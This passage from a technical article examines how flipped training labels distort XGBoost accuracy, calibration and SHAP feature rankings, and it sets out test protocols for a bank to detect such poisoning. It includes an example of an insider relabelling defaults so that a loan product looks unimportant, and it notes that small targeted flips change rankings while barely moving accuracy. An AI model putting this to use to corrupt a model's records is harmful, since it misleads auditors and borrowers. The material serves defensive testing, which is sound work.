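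*Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* (2023) proves that with log-loss, a node stops splitting on its own only if every possible split would leave both sides with the same label mix as the node. Random flips almost never produce such a node. XGBoost therefore depends on its settings to stop splitting, and its default γ of 0 sets no minimum gain for a split.

The default `min_child_weight` slows the process. Under log-loss, no example has a Hessian above 0.25, so a leaf can never contain just one example. Where the model predicts 0.9, a leaf needs at least 12 examples, and at 0.99 it needs 102. But the restriction weakens as the process continues. The six examples in the pocket now have Hessians of almost 0.25 each, so the next tree can separate as few as five of them, where the previous tree needed all six. Leaves from different trees can also isolate one example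 if it is the only one they share.

Eisenbürger and colleagues observed this drift when they trained XGBoost for 100 rounds on Dry Bean, a dataset of seven bean varieties, with 10% of the labels flipped. At the start, the model mostly predicted the true classes of the flipped training examples. By about round 60 under pair noise, and round 95 under symmetric noise, it was as likely to predict the flipped label as the true one. They ran each experiment only once, so the exact rounds may vary.

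Splits of this kind also distort importance. They fall more often on features with many distinct values, because such features offer more places to cut. One example is a single decision tree that uses only A and an irrelevant continuous feature C, and grows until every leaf is pure. The labels have a variance of 0.25, and the tree's splits must remove all of it. On clean labels, A's split removes 0.16 and receives 64% of the importance, while C receives the other 36%. At 20% symmetric noise, A's split removes only 0.058, so A's share drops to 23% and C's rises to 77%. Li and Melikechi proved a general version of this result, in which a fully grown tree attributes all the leftover noise to the continuous feature.

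The effect should be weaker in XGBoost, because its trees are shallow by default and each new tree can return to A. Simulations by Li and Melikechi are consistent with this. They added tiny random amounts to the values of binary features, which gave these features as many possible boundaries as continuous ones, then measured how often a relevant feature ranked above an irrelevant one. In the simplest setting, this change raised a random forest's score from 0.80 to 0.94, but XGBoost's went from 0.86 to 0.84, a difference within normal variation. XGBoost still showed the bias on a thyroid dataset with 25 features. When they added a shuffled, useless copy of each feature and ran a selection procedure based on XGBoost's importances, it picked an average of 2.7 of the copies, all of them continuous. None of these tests flipped labels, so any estimate of how much flipping strengthens the bias in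 XGBoost is an inference.

These late splits should affect the importance measures differently. A split that separates six examples adds as much to the split count as the first split of the first tree, but adds little to total gain. If a continuous feature's split count rises while its average gain and average cover fall, the model may therefore be fitting wrong labels, although ordinary overfitting to correctly labelled but unpredictable outcomes would produce the same pattern.

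### SHAP values shrink by different amounts

SHAP values add up to the score in log-odds, a property that *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) calls local accuracy. When label noise moves a score closer to zero, the total attributed to the features therefore shrinks, by an amount that depends on how confident the prediction was.

Suppose the model trains long enough to match the recorded rates but not long enough to fit individual flipped examples. At 20% symmetric noise, a true probability p becomes 0.6p + 0.2:

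| True probability | Recorded probability | Log-odds, clean | Log-odds, noisy | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 58% |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

Flipped labels multiply scores near zero by roughly 1 − 2η, as they do first-round leaf values. Confident scores shrink much more because, at η = 0.2, no recorded label can have a probability above 0.8, so the log-odds cannot exceed 1.39.

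In a model that contains both A and B, flipped labels reduce the SHAP value of the weaker feature, B, by a larger proportion than A's. When A and B are both high, the score falls from 3.04 to 1.22, and when A is high and B is low, it falls from 1.35 to 0.74. B's mean absolute SHAP value is half the difference between these scores, so it drops from 0.85 to 0.24, while A's drops from 2.20 to 0.98. A has already brought the score close to the ceiling, so B can add little. If an analyst converts these values to percentages, A's share rises from 72% to 80%, although A is no more informative about the bank's borrowers than before. If each feature is alone in its own model, A loses the larger proportion, with its value falling from 2.20 to 1.05 and B's from 0.85 to 0.49.

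The calculation stops holding once later trees begin to isolate flipped examples, because the leaves of those trees give SHAP values to features like C and push some scores past the ceiling. The ranking can also depend on which SHAP algorithm is used. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives an example of two decision trees that make identical predictions but have different feature rankings under "path-dependent" TreeSHAP, which uses the trees' internal structure. The marginal version, which depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, ranks the features the same way for both trees. Flips that rearrange the splits could therefore change a path-dependent ranking without changing any prediction.

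## Measuring the loss of accuracy

The worked examples so far had two features and 1,000 rows. To measure how flipped labels affect a real model, a tester can flip some of the training labels on purpose, retrain, and compare the new model with one trained on the original labels. The measured effect depends heavily on how the tester scores the two models.

### The test, step by step

Suppose the bank has records of 20,000 past loans, and its staff have checked the outcomes of 4,000 of them, chosen at random. The test has six steps:

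1. Set the 4,000 checked loans aside as a clean holdout. Nobody may use them to choose settings, decide when to stop training or pick an approval threshold.
2. Split the other 16,000 loans into training and validation rows, and train a baseline model on the labels as recorded.
3. Flip a share η of the training and validation labels, in the pattern that the threat model describes. Leave the features and the holdout alone.
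4. Retrain with the baseline's settings and score both models on the holdout.
5. Retune the settings on the flipped validation labels, retrain and score again.
6. Repeat from step 2 with a new split and new flips, at least ten times, and report the average loss and its spread.

The validation labels need flips too, because a bank with corrupted records would tune its model on them. If the 16,000 recorded labels already contain errors, the test measures only the damage from the added flips. Adding 10% random flips to records that are already 5% wrong makes 14% of them wrong, not 15%, because some flips correct existing errors.

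The loss of accuracy with fixed settings isolates the effect of the labels. The loss after retuning is closer to what the bank would see in practice, since a competent analyst adjusts the settings to the data. In the previous section, for example, a γ of 10 kept a useful split on clean labels but removed it at 20% noise, and retuning might have restored it.

Each repeat needs new flips and a new random seed. By default, XGBoost uses every row and feature for each tree, so changing the seed alone should produce the same model again. Single runs can give odd results. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained each model once per flip rate. On pictures of clothing, their random forest lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with 5% of the training labels flipped, 0.6 with 10% and 0.2 with 20%. The extra wrong labels probably didn't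 help the forest, because with 2,000 test images each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and differences this small could easily be chance. Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*, also ran XGBoost and several other models only once per condition.

### What to report beside accuracy

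When one class is rare, accuracy can stay high even if flipped labels make the model much worse at detecting that class. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 holdout loans defaulted. A model that catches 160 of these defaults and wrongly flags 40 good loans is 98% accurate. If flipped labels leave it catching only 80 defaults and wrongly flagging 10 good loans, its accuracy is still 96.8%, but its recall for defaults (the share of true defaults it catches) has fallen from 80% to 40%. The tester should report recall for each class.

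Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. At 20% symmetric noise, a model that matches the recorded default rates predicts 74% for a group in which 90% actually default, and 26% for a group in which 10% do. Its accuracy doesn't change, but its Brier score rises from 0.090 to 0.116. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. A bank that set interest rates from these predictions would undercharge its riskiest borrowers and overcharge its safest.

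AUC, a popular measure, does not detect this problem because it depends only on the order of the predictions. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive higher than a random negative. The choice of threshold also matters, because the same noise caps this model's predictions at 80%, so a rule that rejects applicants with predictions above 85% would reject nobody.

### What happens without a clean holdout

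Suppose each test label flips independently with probability η, and the model's true accuracy is A. The model agrees with the recorded label if it is right and the label is intact, or if it is wrong and the label has flipped. With two classes, its measured accuracy is therefore

A(1 − η) + (1 − A)η.

If 20% of the test labels are flipped, a model that is 95% accurate on the true labels will have a measured accuracy of 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. This is 18 points too low, because the model's accuracy on the true labels is still 95%.

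| True accuracy | Measured, 10% of test labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 59% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% | 58% |
| 70% | 66% | 62% | 54% |

Differences in measured accuracy between models shrink by a factor of 1 − 2η, so at 20% noise a five-point gap looks like three. A tester who knows η can recover the true accuracy by subtracting η from the measured figure and dividing by 1 − 2η. The division also magnifies sampling error. For the 95% accurate model at 20% noise, matching the precision of a clean holdout would take about ten times as many examples.

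The correction fails when the flips are related to the model's mistakes. The targeted flips in the previous section made a 70% accurate model look 90% accurate. Flipped test labels also hide poor calibration. In the first group above, the recorded default rate would be 74%, matching the model's prediction.

Measuring accuracy on a test set with flipped labels can mislead. In *Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees*, Nowroozi, Jadalla and colleagues (2024) trained random forests to detect malicious web addresses, using six datasets of 1,000 addresses each, and flipped 2% to 5% of the training labels at random. They reported an "attack success rate" of 50% to 65%, which they calculated as the forest's accuracy on a test set with flipped labels. Averaged over the six datasets, this rate was 57% with 2% of the training labels flipped and 58% with 5%,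 so it hardly changed with the size of the attack.

Nowroozi and colleagues also found that accuracy on the training set fell to about 95% at the highest flip rate, but they measured it against the flipped labels. With 24 of the 790 training labels flipped, a forest that still classified every address correctly would score 96.96%. The forests for three of the six datasets scored exactly that, so the attack may have done them little or no harm.

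### Ten models on one malware dataset

The most direct comparison of boosting libraries is *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (January 2025). Bhargava and Stamp trained ten models to sort 8,054 malware samples into seven families, then flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family at random.

On clean labels, five models reached about 98% accuracy or more: XGBoost, LightGBM (another boosting library), a random forest, a simple neural network, and an older type of gradient boosting machine (GBM). As the flip rate rose, XGBoost and LightGBM lost accuracy almost identically, and only slightly more slowly than the random forest, whose accuracy fell in a nearly straight line up to 60% flips. The GBM lost far less accuracy, about as little as the neural network, which was the best model overall. The accuracy of a support vector machine, which separates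 classes by the widest possible margin, barely changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. Bhargava and Stamp published these results only as graphs.

A model can tolerate 60% wrong labels more easily with seven classes than with two. If each flipped label moves to a random other family, 40% of a family's samples keep the correct label, while each of the six wrong families receives only 10%. The correct label remains the most common until about 86% of labels are wrong, compared with 50% when there are two classes.

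Bhargava and Stamp do not explain why the GBM did so much better than the newer libraries, and they do not report their settings. Different defaults might be the reason. Scikit-learn's standard gradient-boosting classifier uses trees of depth 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 6 and 0.3 in XGBoost. Shallower trees have larger leaves, and a lower learning rate slows the fitting of individual wrong labels. Rerunning the experiment with the same depth, learning rate and number of rounds in each library would test this explanation. The libraries may also differ in other ways. *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) reports that LightGBM was considerably more vulnerable to outliers than XGBoost in exploratory tests, but these used extreme numerical targets, not flipped classes.

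The dataset is also very unbalanced. Four of the seven families have only 253 samples between them, so a model that never recognised any of the four could still be 97% accurate. Bhargava and Stamp used only this dataset and do not mention repeating the runs.

There is also some doubt about which labels they flipped. Their introduction describes an attack on the test set, but their account of the experiments describes flipping training labels. The graphs fit the second description better. If they had flipped 60% of the test labels, even a perfect model would have scored only 40%, but the support vector machine's accuracy hardly changed.

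### Other comparisons of model families

Random forests were also sensitive to flipped labels in an earlier benchmark. Le Baher, Lemaire and Trinquart (2020), in *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers*, trained ten classifiers on 14 datasets at 12 noise levels, flipping only the training labels, for a total of 42,000 runs including repeats. Random forests did very well on clean labels but were among the worst models on noisy ones, while the performance of logistic regression and a linear support vector machine fell only slightly.

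Khan and Abusaqer found the opposite on two ten-class image datasets. With up to 20% of the training labels flipped, their forests lost at most 0.75 points of accuracy, while logistic regression lost up to 7.1 and a linear support vector machine up to 6.6. They scored every model on clean test labels and did not test boosted trees.

Le Baher and colleagues replaced XGBoost's log-loss with other losses and set `min_child_weight` to 0, which removes the usual limit on small leaves, so their results are weak evidence about the default model. The results still show why a tester should report accuracy on clean labels as well as the loss of accuracy under noise. Versions of XGBoost with losses designed for noisy labels kept a larger share of their original performance than the other versions, but they started from a much lower level, so on most datasets the other versions still beat them unless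 the noise was very high. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) covers both by plotting each method's rank on clean labels against its increase in error under noise.

Boosting did better in Lan and colleagues' Android experiment, where random mislabelling reduced the accuracy of boosted trees far less than that of a neural network.

More recent comparisons include pretrained models for tables. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. It takes a new table's labelled rows as input and makes predictions without further training, so it has no boosting rounds in which to fit wrong labels.

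Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ITBoost*, compared TabPFN with the boosting libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on Jasmine, a dataset of 2,984 rows. On clean labels, TabPFN was 83.2% accurate and the three libraries were between 79.6% and 80.9%. All four became less accurate as noise increased. TabPFN stayed ahead, but its accuracy fell more steeply when class-dependent noise was severe. Su and colleagues left every model at its default settings and used them all as baselines for their own method. They show the noise results only as curves, and they don't specify in their evaluation protocol whether the test labels stayed clean.

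*TabICLv2* (2026) presents another pretrained model and tests it on six two-class datasets, with up to 50% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Over five random splits, the model tended to lose less performance than tree-based methods. The two comparisons suggest that random flips harm pretrained models less than boosted trees, but the evidence is weak because they cover only seven datasets in total and both come from developers promoting their own methods.

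Two studies that did not test boosted trees also found TabPFN robust to label noise. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, flipped up to 35% of the labels in an artificial dataset and saw no fall in AUC. The task was fairly easy, with 6,000 rows and only two useful features. A perfectly fitted model would keep the same AUC at this noise level, even though its prediction for a true probability of 90% would drop to 62%. *TabPFN* (2025) compares the model with simpler classifiers on other simulated data and reports that noisy labels only slightly reduced TabPFN's performance.

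### Why the studies disagree about boosting

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define the noise level. The same stated level of 50% can mean very different numbers of wrong labels:

| Source | What the researchers did at 50% | Labels actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and Stamp | Flipped half the labels in each family | 50% |
| *TabICLv2* | Replaced half the labels with random ones | About 25%, if the random labels are evenly split between two classes |
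| Le Baher and colleagues | Flipped a number of labels equal to half the smaller class | 12.5%, if the smaller class makes up 25% of the data |

In the largest dataset that Le Baher and colleagues used, the smaller class made up only 1.8% of the rows. Even at their 100% noise level, they flipped 1.8% of the labels, which may be why every model looked stable on that dataset.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the type of noise. Models that average over many rows cope better with random flips, but averaging doesn't help once class-dependent or targeted flips have reversed the majority label. A model's rank under random flips is therefore a poor guide to its rank under attack. The Timber attack, for example, severely damaged random forests by choosing which labels to flip.

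The measured loss of accuracy can also depend on the number of boosting rounds. Boosting's reputation for coping badly with wrong labels comes partly from AdaBoost, an older algorithm that gives misclassified examples more weight in each round, and partly from a 2008 theorem by Long and Servedio about random flips. In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) ran AdaBoost on simulated data with 20 irrelevant features. The correct label was the same for every example, but 20% of the training examples had the other label. The model misclassified 14.3% of new examples after nine rounds, 1.8% after 100 and 0.08% after 1,000, although it still fitted every wrong training label.

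The extra rounds helped because Wyner and colleagues used trees with up to 256 leaves. These trees isolated the wrong labels in tiny regions, and combining many trees shrank the regions further. If the test had stopped after nine rounds, AdaBoost would have seemed sensitive to wrong labels. XGBoost may behave differently, since Eisenbürger and colleagues found that its predictions for flipped training examples moved towards the wrong labels as training went on.

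Tuning affects the comparison too. Le Baher et al. and Su et al. kept each model's settings fixed as the noise increased. Their results therefore reflect how well the chosen settings suit noisy labels as much as how robust the algorithm is. XGBoost with shallow trees and a low learning rate might rank quite differently from XGBoost with its default settings.

Flipped labels in the test data can make every model seem to lose more accuracy than it does. This mistake is easy to make in cross-validation, where the tester divides the data into several parts, or folds, and uses each in turn as the test set. A script that flips labels before dividing the table will put wrong labels in every test fold. At a 20% flip rate, even a perfect model would then score only about 80%. The script should divide the table first and then, in each round, flip labels only in the training folds.

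## Measuring the shift in feature importance

Retraining a model often changes its feature rankings, even when the labels stay the same. To attribute a change to flipped labels, a tester therefore has to show that it is larger than retraining alone would cause.

This case uses the same 1,000 examples as before, half of them positive, and the same feature A, which matches the label on 900 of them. Feature B is now almost a copy of A. The two disagree on only 40 examples, where A matches the label 24 times and B 16 times. A's first-round gain is 320 and B's is 307, so the first tree splits on A. Flipping six labels, three from each class, among the 24 examples where A was right changes the gains to 310 for A and 317 for B, so the tree splits on B instead. A flip rate of 0.6% has changed the top feature, but using B instead of A would lower the model's accuracy only from 90% to 89.2%.

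Chance can also put B ahead. If the tester draws 1,000 rows at random with replacement, B comes out ahead in about 9% of draws with clean labels and about 71% after the six flips. Comparing one clean model with one flipped model therefore can't show whether the flips or chance put B ahead. With 20 models of each kind, B should lead in about two of the clean models and 14 of the flipped ones.

### Separating the flips from ordinary retraining

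The bank can reuse its 4,000 checked loans and the training rows from the accuracy test.

1. Choose 1,000 of the checked loans as reference rows. Keep these rows, the SHAP algorithm and its settings the same throughout.
2. Draw a new sample of the training rows with replacement and train a model on the recorded labels with a new random seed. Repeat until there are 20 baseline models.
3. Compute every feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the reference rows, then divide by the total so that the shares add up to 100%.
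4. Compare every pair of baseline models. The 190 pairs show how much rankings vary anyway.
5. Flip training labels in the pattern that the threat model describes, and train 20 more models with the same settings, new samples and new seeds. If the pattern is random, draw new flips for each model.
6. Compare each flipped model with each baseline model, and check whether these 400 pairs agree less than the baseline pairs do.

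The 400 pairs come from only 40 models, so a significance test that treated the pairs as independent would exaggerate the evidence. A permutation test avoids this by repeatedly dividing the 40 models at random into two groups of 20 and counting how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

The models trained on flipped labels should also be compared with each other. If they disagree more than the baseline models do but have the same average ranking, the flips have made the ranking less reproducible without shifting it in a consistent direction. Random flips should mostly have this effect, because they shrink all the gains together and leave the choice between features with similar gains to chance. Flips that depend on the features should change the average ranking.

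The settings need to stay fixed because they affect stability too. In the retraining experiments of *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023), SHAP explanations of random forests were generally less stable with deeper trees. Eisenbürger and colleagues found that XGBoost moves towards the wrong labels gradually, so a feature ranking taken after 20 boosting rounds may show much less damage than one taken after 100.

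Reference rows should come from outside the training set. Caraker and colleagues kept separate rows for computing SHAP values because features that a model has used to memorise training examples would otherwise look too important. *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* (2022) supports this choice, reporting that scores computed on held-out data generally identified irrelevant features better.

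The tester can also check that the chosen importance measure responds to labels. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who trained the same type of model on randomly shuffled labels and compared the explanations. For images, one popular method still produced ambiguous pictures that could mislead a user. If shuffling all the labels barely changed the bank's feature ranking, the measure would be of little use for detecting a 5% flip rate.

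### Scoring the difference between two rankings

Suppose an insider wants one loan product to look unimportant, and so relabels its buyers' defaults as repayments. The table shows invented results for one baseline model and one model trained on the flipped labels.

| Feature | Clean: mean absolute SHAP | Clean: share | Clean: rank | Flipped: mean absolute SHAP | Flipped: share | Flipped: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
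| Income | 0.70 | 35% | 1 | 0.36 | 36% | 1 |
| Debt | 0.50 | 25% | 2 | 0.28 | 28% | 2 |
| Loan product | 0.40 | 20% | 3 | 0.06 | 6% | 5 |
| Years in job | 0.30 | 15% | 4 | 0.18 | 18% | 3 |
| Account age | 0.10 | 5% | 5 | 0.12 | 12% | 4 |

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares the order of every pair of features. If C pairs keep their order, D pairs reverse it and there are n features without ties, then

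τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Kendall's τ runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Five features make ten pairs. Loan product has fallen below years in job and account age, which reverses two pairs, and the other eight have kept their order, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

Top-k Jaccard overlap considers only the k highest-ranked features. It is the number of features in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one. With k = 3, the lists share income and debt, and four features appear in at least one list, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. With k = 2, the overlap would be 1, and the tester would miss the change. It is therefore best to choose k before seeing the results.

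With only five features, neither score is far from chance. A random reordering has a τ of at least 0.6 about 12% of the time, and two random sets of three features have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.46. The baseline pairs are a better standard than any fixed threshold. If they also often have a τ of 0.6, that value is not evidence of corruption.

The two measures can also disagree. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) compares explanations of intrusion detectors before and after tiny changes to the inputs. For attack traffic, XGBoost's average top-five overlap had a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.80, but its Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of all the features, was above 0.96. Replacing one of the top five features lowers the overlap to 0.67 but may hardly affect a correlation over a long list. The random forest's top-five overlap was higher, at 0.83 to 0.88.

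Half the sum of the absolute changes in share measures how much importance moved, which neither of the earlier measures does. In the table, the changes are 1, 3, 14, 3 and 7 percentage points, so half the sum is 14 points, which is the share that loan product lost to the other features.

Shares are necessary because label noise makes SHAP values smaller overall. In the table, the value for years in job falls from 0.30 to 0.18, although its share rises from 15% to 18%. Total gain also needs to be converted to shares. Shares don't remove every effect of this shrinkage, because symmetric noise can still raise the stronger feature's share, as it did for A in the earlier calculation. The tester should report the raw totals beside the shares and enter a zero for any feature that XGBoost leaves out of its importance table.

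Permutation importance requires checked evaluation labels as well as fixed rows. In the original five-tree model, A's permutation importance was 0.40. Randomly flipping 20% of the evaluation labels lowers the measured importance to 0.24, although the model is unchanged. Targeted flips can raise the measured importance instead. After the 20% targeted flips, the model relied on B, the wrong feature, whose importance is 0.20 on clean labels but would be 0.40 on evaluation labels with the same targeted errors. B would then look as important as A did in the original model.

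### Correlated features swap places without an attack

First-mover bias is one reason feature rankings are unstable on clean labels. Suppose income and monthly spending carry nearly the same information. The first tree may split on income because it is very slightly better, which removes part of the shared signal from the errors. According to Caraker and colleagues, the remaining errors still slightly favour income, so later trees keep splitting on it. Another training run might start with monthly spending and assign it most of the importance, although both models predict equally well.

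They tested this with XGBoost on artificial data with 5,000 rows and 50 features, divided into ten groups of five. Features within a group were correlated and equally informative about a numerical target. They ran each method 50 times, on new data each time, and measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between the importance rankings.

| Method | Stability, correlation 0 | Stability, correlation 0.9 |
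|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 |
| Average over retrained models | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 |

DASH, the paper's own method, trains 200 models with different settings, keeps those that predict nearly as well as the best, selects up to 30 that use different features, and averages their SHAP values. Retraining 30 models with new seeds and averaging their SHAP values did just as well in this test, so the averaging seems to matter more than the selection.

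The largest model had the longest sequence of trees and the least stable rankings, which fits their explanation. However, it also predicted worse than the others, with a typical error of 0.73 at correlation 0.9 compared with 0.59 for DASH, so poor fitting may account for some of its instability.

The gap was far larger on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9. When Caraker and colleagues changed only the seeds, the usual method of explaining the single best model had a stability of 0.376, while DASH reached 0.925. An auditor who saw a stability of 0.376 after a suspected attack could easily mistake it for a sign of serious corruption.

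Another experiment combined seven data samples with seven model seeds. For the best single model, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in importance and the data sample for 38%, so the bank's baseline models need both new seeds and new samples. If the tester varied only the seeds, the baseline range would be too narrow, and harmless changes would look like damage. Averaging the SHAP shares within each group of 20 models before comparing the groups cancels many of the arbitrary choices between correlated features, but not an error that all 20 models learn from the flipped labels.

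Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no way of ranking correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it puts the features in the order of their importance in each model.
- It is stable, meaning that it gives the same order for every retrained model.
- It is complete, meaning that it never declares a tie.

For the proof, suppose that one training run makes income more important than monthly spending and another reverses them. A stable and complete ranking must use the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that retraining can reverse the order. This assumption clearly holds when two features are interchangeable, but it is harder to say how often it matters in practice.

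When two features are interchangeable, each order is equally likely, so two training runs rank them in opposite orders half the time. Caraker and colleagues measured a reversal rate of 48% on the Breast Cancer data. If one feature is slightly better, reversals are less common. The near-copies in the opening example would swap places in about 16% of pairs of samples. Of 77 public datasets, 68% showed some instability.

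Their formulas for the size of the effect are less reliable. For a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts 5.3 times as many splits on the favoured feature as on the others in its group, but the actual ratio in XGBoost models of depth 6 was 1.9. They describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions, and the impossibility proof doesn't depend on them.

They also provide a test for unstable pairs, which the bank can run on its baseline models before flipping anything. For each pair of features, take the difference in importance in each of M models and compute

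Z = average difference / (standard deviation / √M).

If Z is between −1.96 and 1.96, the order is too uncertain to report. With 25 models, an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.08, Z is 1.25, so the bank should treat the two features as tied. Their formula for the number of models needed to settle this order, 2.71 × (0.08/0.02)², gives 44. No number of models would settle the order of two truly interchangeable features. If a tied pair swaps places after the flips, the swap alone is not evidence of corruption, although a fall in the pair's combined share might be.

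### Features with many values attract the leftover noise

The bias towards continuous features described earlier can also be mistaken for an attack. To show its size, Li and Melikechi simulated a target that depended equally on one continuous and one binary feature, plus noise with the same variance as either feature. As the sample size increased, fully grown decision trees gave the continuous feature two-thirds of the importance and the binary feature one-third. When they added tiny random amounts to the binary feature, the two features received equal importance.

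Flipped labels add to this noise, so a rise in the importance of account age might mean only that more labels are wrong somewhere. Ordinary changes can produce the same rise even when every label is correct. For example, if borrowers become harder to predict during a recession, their labels contain more unexplained variation.

The tester can check whether the models are fitting noise by adding two columns of random numbers, one continuous and one binary, before training any of them. If the continuous column gains importance after the flips and the binary one doesn't, the models probably are fitting noise. If the loan product feature loses much of its importance while the random columns change little, that would suggest a more specific cause.

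Li and Melikechi's theory concerns importance scores computed from splits in ordinary decision trees. SHAP values can have some of the same bias, because extra splits on a continuous feature also change the predictions, but the theory doesn't quantify that effect.

### What experiments have found after corrupting labels

The study closest in aim to this question, published in the journal *Information* in December 2025, presents a framework that combines label flipping with explanations of model predictions. Its developers trained seven models to classify 50,000 film reviews as positive or negative: logistic regression, a decision tree, two simple neural networks, a convolutional network, a Bayesian recurrent network and the pretrained language model DistilBERT. They flipped 30%, 50% or 75% of the training labels at random. They explained predictions with LIME, which changes the words in a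 text, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

For logistic regression trained with 75% of its labels flipped, LIME's explanation of a single review gave high weight to the neutral words "movie", "book" and "view". The developers also define a drift score, the cosine distance between a clean model's LIME weights and a poisoned model's, but give no values for it in the text.

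The accuracy figures raise further doubts. With two classes, flipping 75% of the labels at random is equivalent to flipping 25% and then swapping the class names, so a model trained on those labels should mostly predict the wrong class. Logistic regression did, with a reported accuracy below 25%, although its confusion matrix for the same condition gives 48%. But DistilBERT's accuracy was close to 90%, and the Bayesian network's was above 85%. It is hard to see how either could learn the correct classes from such labels, so the flipping may not have worked as described for these two models.

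The developers recommend monitoring explanations because explanations may change before accuracy noticeably falls. Their experiment could not test this because the lowest flip rate was 30%, at which logistic regression's accuracy had already dropped to about 72%, and they carried out most of the LIME analysis at a 75% flip rate.

*On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise* (2023) tests graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules, at lower flip rates. One of its scores measures how much a prediction worsens when the parts that the explainer marked as important are removed. This score fell substantially with 20% label noise or less, then gradually recovered once more than half of the labels were wrong. By then the networks were predicting the reversed labels but had found the important features again. XGBoost's first-round gains have the same symmetry,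 since the factor (1 − 2η)² is 0.36 at flip rates of both 20% and 80%. An importance table can therefore look normal even when a model has learned its two classes in reverse.

Other researchers have plotted permutation importance for brain-signal classifiers after flipping 5% to 75% of the training labels, and have studied how class noise changes which features selection methods choose. Le Baher and colleagues did include XGBoost in their benchmark. They say that label noise might harm feature ranking, but they set out to measure only predictive performance.

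Two experiments used models closer to gradient-boosted trees, but with kinds of noise other than flipped labels. *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021) uses 5,000 examples with six features, the first three unrelated to the target. In the low-noise setting, XGBoost's own importance scores and SHAP both rated the fourth and fifth features above the three irrelevant ones. When the noise parameter doubled, both methods gave all five features similar scores. The sixth feature, which was the strongest, ranked first in both settings. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that, in datasets where the answer depended on two features together, noise lowered the importance of both under every explanation method tested on single decision trees.

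A search up to October 2026 found no experiment that isolates how deliberate label flipping changes XGBoost's feature ranking. The nearest evidence suggests that noise makes weak features hard to tell from irrelevant ones before it lowers the rank of a strong feature, which agrees with the calculations for symmetric noise. This evidence hardly applies to an attacker who chooses flips to promote one feature over another. The worked examples are the only basis for estimating the size of the shift in that case.

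### Using importance drift as an alarm

A bank that retrains its model every month could raise an alarm whenever the importance ranking changes more than usual. This might catch corruption that an accuracy test misses. In the opening example, six flipped labels changed the leading feature but lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The alarm also works without correct outcomes for recent loans, because SHAP values don't need labels once the model is trained.

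Comparing importance rankings can miss two kinds of corruption. Symmetric noise shrinks the importances without necessarily changing their order, although a fall in the raw SHAP totals may reveal it. Averaging over all the reference rows can also hide an attack on a small group of cases. If flipped labels raise one feature's absolute SHAP value by 1.0 for 2% of the rows, its overall importance rises by only 0.02. The bank should therefore compute separate rankings for each loan product and each supplier's borrowers, with enough reference rows in every group.

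False alarms may be the bigger problem. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of a malware detector on Android apps from successive months between 2013 and 2025. The Jaccard distance between consecutive top-100 feature lists was usually close to 0.9, meaning they shared only about 18 features, even though nobody had deliberately poisoned the data. On an older dataset of Android apps, the lists were more stable and became steadily more so.

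An alarm set at a distance of 0.5 would have gone off almost every month on the newer data. Some of that distance probably came from sampling, since Haque and colleagues explained predictions for only 100 apps per month. Comparing two random samples from the same month would show how much. Much of the rest may reflect real changes in Android and its malware. XGBoost models trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 had an average F1 score of 97% on new apps from those years, but only 56% on apps from 2016 and 2017.

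Natural drift doesn't always change feature importance either, so a steady ranking is weak evidence that nothing has changed. In one set of tests in *FMMO* (2026), the inputs drifted while the top five features and their average SHAP values stayed the same. A separate method applied directly to the data detected the drift. Adding uniform noise, by contrast, changed the SHAP rankings substantially on most of the datasets.

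Attacks on test inputs can also trigger the feature-importance alarm, and much of the published evidence on unstable explanations concerns such attacks rather than corrupted training data. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) describes small, deliberate changes to the inputs of trained models that shifted SHAP values considerably, while AUC stayed within a few percentage points of its original value. The models themselves had not changed, so this result can't be used to estimate the effect of flipped training labels.

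The bank can narrow down the cause of an alarm by changing one thing at a time:

| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What a shift suggests |
|---|---|---|
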